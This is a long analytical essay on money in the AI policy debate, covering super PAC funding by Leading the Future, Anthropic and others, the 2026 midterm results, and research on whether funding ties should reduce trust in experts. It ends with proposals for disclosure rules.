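No row is complete, but people who argue that China is behind the opposition combine the rows, which makes their case look stronger. They take the secrecy from the fake accounts, the government control from state media and the victories from the socialist party's campaigns, and describe them as one operation. The accounts that China probably paid for reached almost nobody, and there is no proof that China pays the organisers who did reach people.

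The distinction matters more now that officials may act on the claim. House Democrats fear that the government will use the tax system against charities for their opinions. In a statement on Capitol Releases, they say that the IRS never answered a letter they sent in April, and they cite a *New York Post* report that Bessent and his aides were preparing audits of groups they regard as opponents of the administration. Roth also worries that reports of foreign influence will discredit valid criticism. A charity should be held accountable if it breaks the rules on political activity or hides its finances, but it does neither by opposing a data center.

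To show that Singham's groups broke the Foreign Agents Registration Act, Justice Department investigators would have to prove that the groups acted at a foreign client's request or under its direction or control, and the public evidence doesn't show that. The client wouldn't have to be China, because the act can treat an American citizen as a foreign client if his permanent home is abroad, and Singham lives in Shanghai. A court could therefore rule that his groups should have registered as his agents without deciding whether Beijing was involved with them.

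## Who pays for the political campaigns on each side?

AI risk critics also make claims about hidden funding. The most detailed come from Tyler Johnston's study for the newsletter Model Republic, published on 25 September 2026, 17 days after Jacob Coxon resigned. Johnston argues that people linked to the AI industry and the White House drove much of the hostility towards AI safety advocates that followed the resignation. Sacks and others had called the safety movement a paid operation, and Johnston replies that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Johnston is a party to this dispute because he runs The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

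He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and to help identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. The nine lines of attack he lists include linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, one of the evaluators Dario Amodei wanted inside the companies. Versions of these attacks had long circulated, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

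Johnston found that many of the most active accounts belonged to overlapping political and business interests. He names Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, and Alliance for the Future, a dark-money group that opposes regulation. He also names the White House, the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of the advocacy.

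### Does the study show a coordinated campaign?

Johnston looked for accounts that were attacking AI safety advocates, so their frequent attacks are unsurprising. Their affiliations are more informative, because his keywords didn't select for them. But people on both sides who post constantly about AI policy often work in the industry or in politics. To show that industry-linked accounts played an unusual part, he would have needed a comparison group, such as accounts that defended Coxon in the same week, and his description of his method doesn't mention one. A search for Coxon's defenders would probably have found safety nonprofits and their donors. Parker Thayer used that kind of overlap as evidence of the opposite conspiracy.

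The timing is also weak evidence. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, so anyone who disagreed with them had a reason to say so that week, paid or not. The sudden rise is about as likely without coordination as with it.

Johnston does not trace a payment or an instruction to the people who posted. Some of the accounts were open about their aims. When Leading the Future launched, it announced that it would oppose politicians it thought were holding back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025), so its arguments against regulation are no surprise. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, so some of the backlash would have happened without it. These critics include Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams (who calls himself the "Health Ranger") and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

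The study shows that organisations with a stake in light regulation joined and amplified the attacks. Johnston could also use the tweets he already has to check whether different accounts posted identical text within a minute of each other, the pattern that exposed South Korea's agents. None of the organisations he named is known to have responded publicly to the study.

### Paid posts

Johnston had used somewhat better evidence in January. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), he pointed out suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, all attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is harder to explain by chance than similar opinions are. It suggests that the influencers had the same talking points, but a lobbyist could have given them those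 without paying them.

A more serious allegation is that the super PAC Leading the Future funded sock puppets, accounts run under a false identity, that posted calls for violence meant to look like the work of the other side. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* attributes this to reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz. If this is right, it involves payment, concealment and direction, none of which Johnston's study shows. Only payment records or testimony from the people who ran the accounts could establish all three. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its summary is careless about funding in at least one respect. It lists OpenAI and Palantir as funders of the super PAC, but Leading the Future's reports name OpenAI's president as a donor, not OpenAI.

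Paid posts are hard to find in official records. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) doesn't require influencers to tell their followers when a political group is paying them. The group must report its own spending, but if it pays a marketing agency, the report may not show whom the agency paid. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

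AI safety groups also pay for online content. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos and other material about AI's dangers. In 2025 the YouTube channel SciShow named the campaign group ControlAI as the sponsor of a video about losing control of AI. Because SciShow disclosed the sponsor, viewers can allow for it, but ControlAI probably still influenced the choice of subject.

The safety side also tests its messages professionally. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, researches the public's worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present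 problems such as jobs and data centers, then discussing the attack on Hugging Face, and leaving catastrophe for last. This work shows that people planned how to persuade the public, and someone who believes the alarm is a "psyop" could cite it, but campaigners also test messages they sincerely believe.

### Who funds Leading the Future?

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides the states' AI laws. It has two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its organisers copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed.

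Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, shows that the group took in $50.3 million between August and December 2025. Four people gave $12.5 million each: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, and nearly all the rest was bank interest. By the end of March, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their contributions to $25 million each.

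The network has publicly claimed more money and donors than its filings show. According to NOTUS, the committee also named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among its main donors and said it had $70 million in cash, but its filing lists neither man and shows $39.3 million in cash. In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), whereas Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $75.5 million for the main committee up to the end of March.

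Some of the difference may have been money that was promised but not given. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give again and called the matter "so much of a distraction". The rest may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

Another affiliate, Building the Future, spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Transformer lists no income for it as of 30 September, so voters couldn't learn from its third-quarter filing who was paying for its advertisements.

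Ann O'Leary asked about donors with stakes in AI companies. Brockman helps run OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it, so they stand to gain if the network defeats rules that OpenAI would have to follow. This doesn't make Leading the Future an arm of OpenAI, whose staff gave to both sides. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to groups trying to influence AI policy, some OpenAI employees joined employees of Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street in funding Dream NYC, a group allied with the safety side.

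Less is known about two other industry funders. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million by late June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. In February, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend far more, $65 million, mostly on state elections. Innovation Council Action isn't among the groups Gage lists as spending on candidates. It could still have paid for messages about AI policy, which groups usually don't have to report to the FEC unless they ask people to vote for or against someone.

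### Anthropic's $40 million

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. It also has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, early in 2026, and Gage puts the company's total by November at $40 million. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

Anthropic was paying for a campaign for rules that OpenAI's president was spending millions to prevent. This resembles what OpenAI suspected of its critics in 2025, except that Anthropic announced its funding. That funding is good evidence that Anthropic wants to influence regulation, but it isn't evidence that a competitor secretly paid Encode or any of the other nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed.

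*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. News reports that describe the network's campaign spending as Anthropic's are therefore imprecise. Even so, a company that pays for a nonprofit's lobbying and advertising frees the nonprofit to spend other people's gifts on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle that passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from somebody else. Outsiders can't check this because Public First Action doesn't name its other donors, which is embarrassing for a group whose main demand is that AI companies be more open.

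Public First's spending fits poorly with Thayer's theory that the alarm about AI is an operation to help Democrats. The network supported Republicans in Nebraska, Alabama, Texas and Florida. In Florida's 25th District it spent about $857,000 on the Republican challenger, while Leading the Future supported the Democrat. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to a super PAC that works to elect Republican senators. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, connects Brown's recent interest in Republicans with Anthropic's efforts to please the Trump administration. If Shultz is right, Brown's gifts would be self-interested, not part of a plan to elect Democrats.

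### Which side spent more?

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $29 million to $237 million, because they measure different things.

| Total | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Over $237 million | Money that 17 AI-linked committees had raised by June | The Tech Oversight Project |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups, up to September | Campaign Legal Center |
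| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Tech Influence Watch |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs, up to 6 November | Transformer |
| Over $29 million | Spending on candidates by groups that favour the industry, up to late October | Newsweek |

The two largest figures, from The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), measure contributions, much of which the groups hadn't spent. Campaign Legal Center also combines money from Anthropic with money from OpenAI's executives, although they funded opposing campaigns. The smallest figure, from Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), leaves out dark-money groups and everything the safety side spent.

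Gage divides Transformer's count of super PAC spending on candidates between the two sides. Super PACs that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by those on the industry's side. But a third of the $44.4 million went to one primary in New York, and not all of it came from people worried about extinction. For example, teachers' unions helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, which objects mainly to the power of AI companies.

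These totals leave out most of Elon Musk's money. In *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, Landymore (2026) reports that Musk gave more than $445 million to Republican campaigns before the midterms, over five times what all the AI super PACs spent. Musk owns an AI company, but he had many other reasons to want Republicans to win.

### What did the money achieve?

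The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, which covers central Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes an early advertisement against him, with the claim that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him.

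Bores lost, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without obviously gaining a vote there. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After that the money slowed. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. Leading the Future put most of its later money into safe seats. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, give these results for races where the outcome was in doubt:

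| Race | Leading the Future | The safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8M for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
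| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. This is slightly unfair, since Moskowitz won by only five points with its support. But South Carolina was a bad defeat for the network. The industry's support gave Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, something to campaign on, and Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

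Party explains the results in the table better than money does. Every Democrat in these races won and every Republican except Ricketts lost, whichever side of the AI debate was paying. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't refute Hashim, because people who would have voted for a Democrat anyway can still say AI mattered to them.

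Win rates are therefore a poor guide to influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that crypto's Fairshake reached a 92% success rate by spending small sums on near-certain winners. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. The safety side's best record is suspect for a similar reason. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another group that wants to make AI money a political liability, won all 11 of the general-election contests they entered, counting each group's targets separately. But every target except Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, was a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans.

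Some evidence suggests that voters dislike AI money in politics. Guardrails Action, part of the same campaign, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, as Landymore describes the question. However, no super PAC could legally make that donation, and the survey was for a group that wanted a particular answer. The donors' behaviour is better evidence. Brockman decided not to give again, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

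Election results don't show how the spending affects people already in office. A member of Congress who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, even if nobody spends money on her race. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign and says it is committed for several elections. If fear of such spending changes how members vote, the change should appear when Congress takes up federal preemption in 2027, among those who criticised the industry before the Bores primary.

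## If a funding link is real, does it weaken the argument?

Some funding links in the AI debate are well documented. Anthropic has funded a campaign for stricter rules, Andreessen Horowitz has funded one against them, and Coefficient Giving funds much of the research on AI's dangers. Whether this funding weakens the recipients' claims depends on how much of what they say listeners have to take on trust.

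An argument gives reasons that anyone can check. When the fake Chinese accounts complained about electricity prices, they linked to true news stories, and the prices would have been just as high if an honest person had posted the links. Testimony, by contrast, depends on trust in the person giving it. When OpenAI reports that its new monitoring works, outsiders can't repeat the test without OpenAI's records, so it matters that OpenAI gains if they believe the report.

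Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that speakers often ask us to accept a premise on their word. Normally we should, because people are mostly truthful when they have nothing to gain. But if a speaker has a vested interest in the conclusion, we can reasonably remain skeptical of premises we know nothing else about. Bondy doubts that facts about a speaker can ever count against the step from premises to conclusion, which listeners can judge for themselves.

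### Is it a fallacy to mention the money?

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim by its origin and ignore the evidence for it. An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim. Textbooks call the version about money "circumstantial". *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, by Hitchcock, summarizes this version as alleging "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind the opponent's position. Hitchcock doesn't think such arguments are a fallacy.

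The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that attacks on a person are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue, according to Scientific American. His *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) lists questions to ask about an attack on someone's character, which also apply to accusations about funding. The questions are whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether the speaker's honesty matters in the discussion, and whether the accuser concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's word deserves less weight. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but this doesn't affect the evidence that smoking harms the lungs.

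Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, describe an argument about acid rain. Wilma says people exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's remark is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job. But Bob could also have used her job against her if she had called acid rain a serious problem, by accusing her of hypocrisy for working for a polluter. To deal with this, they say Bob's remark must put a burden on Wilma that she can meet, for example by citing an independent agency's investigation. If Bob says that nothing she says can ever be trusted, he is "poisoning the well".

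Dario Amodei is in much the same position as Wilma. When he calls AI dangerous, David Sacks accuses him of regulatory capture, and others ask why he keeps building it. If he called it safe, critics could say he was advertising. A fair accuser should therefore say what answer would be adequate. Amodei's offer to let in outside evaluators resembles Wilma's independent agency.

### Does money change findings?

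In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful. Of the other 75, 10 (13%) reached that conclusion. The industry tie still predicted the conclusion after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic and year.

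BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviewers with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This misreads the result, because the 88 compares odds, not probabilities. Before any adjustment, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for reviewers with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of roughly 90. The corresponding probabilities were 94% and 13%, so reviewers with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a huge difference.

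The effect is much smaller in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and others, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). So if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

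Lundh and his colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and sponsored studies more often did well on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. However, the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers blame a bias that the usual checks can't detect. A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies pay to test products they already have good reason to think will work.

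Partly independent funding may reduce bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

The tobacco and drug results differ too much to establish a standard for how much less to trust sponsored work on AI. They do show that readers have some reason to be cautious about a sponsored study even if they find no mistake in it.

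### How does money affect the results?

Sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask. For example, a drug company can compare its product with a poor alternative, one of several problems with industry sponsorship listed in *Negative pressure wound therapy*. Social media research may have a similar problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. The companies would presumably prefer the first subject, but the study can't prove that industry money caused the pattern.

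Sponsors can also publish good news and withhold bad news. According to the European Environment Agency, the tobacco industry's strategies included funding research that supported its position and suppressing research that didn't. Each published study may be sound, so readers can check every premise and still be misled. An AI company that published only its reassuring safety tests would mislead readers in the same way. It is also not enough for authors to have the final say over the text. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* rejects that defence for a review whose conclusions changed while the tobacco industry was paying for it.

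The third route, choosing whom to fund, requires no dishonesty from anyone who gets the money. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group wanted to test whether patients lived longer. Joel Morganroth and others preferred to measure whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Drug companies funded people like Morganroth, who published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised regulators. The companies cancelled another researcher's contracts when he, Winkle, found potentially deadly side effects. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate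 they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

Morganroth was sincere. He had held the same views before the companies paid him, and they paid him because of those views. Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers who cared only about the truth. The researchers compared two treatments, which worked 50% and 45% of the time on average, but some used methods that made the worse treatment look better. A company gave extra money to researchers whose methods favored its product, which let them run more experiments. Newcomers tended to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. The more the company paid, the less often the community settled on the better treatment.

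Independent funding made matters worse if the independent agency simply rewarded the most productive researchers, because some of them owed their productivity to the company. Similarly, a university may hire an AI safety researcher for her many publications without noticing that one donor paid for most of them. She then looks independent, although the donor's choice of whom to fund affected who got the job. The same applies to a professor who built a career on grants from Google.

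### Ten experts, six with the same funder

An example with invented numbers can show how much less agreement should count when experts share a funder. Suppose ten experts warn of some risk, and six of them have the same funder. An independent expert has a 60% chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't, so each independent warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. Before hearing from anyone, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious.

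| What the reader assumes about the six | Ratio for the six together | Ratio for the other four | Probability that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judged independently | 64 | 16 | 99% |
| They all rely on one analysis, which the funder paid for | 2 | 16 | 78% |
| The funder chose them because they would warn | 1 | 16 | 64% |

The warnings from the four experts without the common funder are enough to raise the probability from 10% to 64%. Someone who dismisses all ten experts because six took the money stays at 10% and ignores most of the useful evidence. Even on the most suspicious assumption, the six experts' warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they neither raise nor lower the probability.

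However, even a small suspicion about how the experts were chosen greatly weakens the evidence. If there is just a 10% chance that the funder picked only people who would warn, the ratio for the six falls from 64 to about 1.4. This is because the chance that six independent experts would all warn is less than 5% even if the risk is serious, whereas six hand-picked ones would all warn whether it is serious or not. A funder who also pays people who disagree with it removes much of this suspicion.

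The calculation also assumes that nobody else gave an opinion. If five more experts who didn't share the funder had said that the risk wasn't serious, they would almost exactly cancel out the four, and the reader's estimate would return to about 10%. A list of people who signed a warning is therefore weak evidence unless the reader has some idea of how many declined. A survey such as the one of 1,580 AI researchers is better in this respect, because it also counts people who aren't worried.

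None of this applies to reasons that readers can check. If one of the six publishes a test that shows a model deceiving its users, and a laboratory with no connection to the funder repeats the test and gets the same result, the funding is no reason to discount it.

#### Ten employees who say it's safe

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company say its next model is safe. They have the same employer, many own its shares, and they have probably seen the same internal tests. People who disagree may never have joined, or may have left, as Jacob Coxon did. The engineers' agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments, and perhaps no stronger than one. It may still be valuable, because the engineers know things about the model that outsiders don't.

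The same discount applies to worried employees. Anthropic attracts people who already take AI risk seriously, so when Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks agree with Coxon, the three warnings aren't independent. The discount also applies to executives. Jensen Huang's remark that the risks are overblown is mostly testimony, so it should be discounted, but anyone can check Yann LeCun's reasons against what the models do.

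### What do accusations do to an audience?

A mention of money seems to affect audiences about as much as a serious flaw in the evidence. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read claims by named scientists, such as "Dr. Martinez", who said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. The topics were unfamiliar or made up, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion.

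Half of the 12 test claims came with a sentence attacking the research or the scientist. Participants might read that Martinez's study had no control group, or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. They then rated the truth of the claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each attack lowered the average rating, compared with the same claim on its own.

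| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist has a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The scientist's degree is from a poor university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first four attacks did not differ significantly from one another in either group, and the last two had no reliable effect. This is worrying, because a study without a control group can hardly show that foot powder prevents cancer, whereas a consultant's study may be good. It may also help explain why people so often accuse their opponents of taking money, since in this experiment saying that a company paid a scientist worked as well as finding a real mistake, while calling him sloppy had almost no effect.

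The participants may have been reasonable to react as they did, because they knew almost nothing about each claim except who had made it and so had to treat it as testimony. They also had no reason to doubt the accusations, and the scientists couldn't reply. People who already have opinions about AI might react less, or might believe only the accusations against the other side. Barnes and colleagues measured what persuades people and did not try to settle whether such accusations should persuade them.

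A later experiment tested the effect of accusations about foreign money. More than 5,000 Americans and Canadians read about an imaginary protest against an oil pipeline, and some also read that intelligence agencies were 75% or 100% certain that a foreign country had helped the protesters. Reading this raised the share who strongly agreed that police should arrest the protesters by about 7 percentage points in the United States and 8 in Canada. It also reduced the share who wanted the government to meet the protesters' demands, although the pipeline ran equally close to a community's water supply in every version.

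The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that participants reacted the same way whether the help came from Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway, and whether it came before or after the protests began. Even environmentalists became more hostile to the protesters. Participants apparently reacted to the word "foreign" and paid little attention to details that ought to matter, such as whether the money could have started the protest. Opponents of data centers have reason to fear the same reaction to Danish or Swiss grants. But real accusations seldom come with a confident finding from an intelligence agency, and a politician's bare assertion may persuade fewer people.

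### What should people have to disclose?

Readers can allow for shared funding only if they know about it. Three quarters of the reviews of passive smoking that Barnes and Bero studied didn't disclose who had paid for them. Journals now have disclosure rules, but these rely on authors to report their own ties. The rules cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers had a tie within these periods, but only 20% mentioned one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

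Editors have similar conflicts of interest. When an academic editor handled a paper, that editor had a recent tie to one of the companies about a third of the time, and none of the published papers disclosed the tie. The true figures are probably higher, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs.

A useful disclosure rule would require the funder's name, the share of the recipient's income it provides, when the funding began, and whether the funder chose the question or saw a draft. The starting date lets readers check whether the recipient held the same view before the money arrived. Donors should disclose their investments in AI companies, and employees who comment on their company's safety should disclose any shares they own in it. Funders should also publish their own lists of grants, so that readers don't have to rely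 on the recipient's memory. Because much of the AI debate takes place outside journals, the rule should cover testimony to Congress, opinion articles and sponsored videos.

Donors sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. An OpenAI engineer who gives money to one of the company's critics could reasonably fear for her career. A donor to a group that opposes data centers might fear the tax audits that the Treasury was reportedly preparing. Publishing a donor's name can also discredit a sound argument if people treat a conflict of interest as seriously as a flawed study, as the experiments on accusations suggest.

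Much of this conflict disappears if the rule covers only large donors. Someone who gives $50 can't decide which researchers have careers, and no group will change its message to keep her. A law could require groups that campaign on AI policy to name anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of their income, and let everyone else stay private. This would usually protect the engineer, but not a rich donor with real enemies. A regulator could keep that donor's name secret and publish a code number, the donor's share of the group's income, and whether the donor owns part of an AI company. If the same number appeared next to six groups, readers would know they shared a funder, although journalists would soon try to identify the donor.
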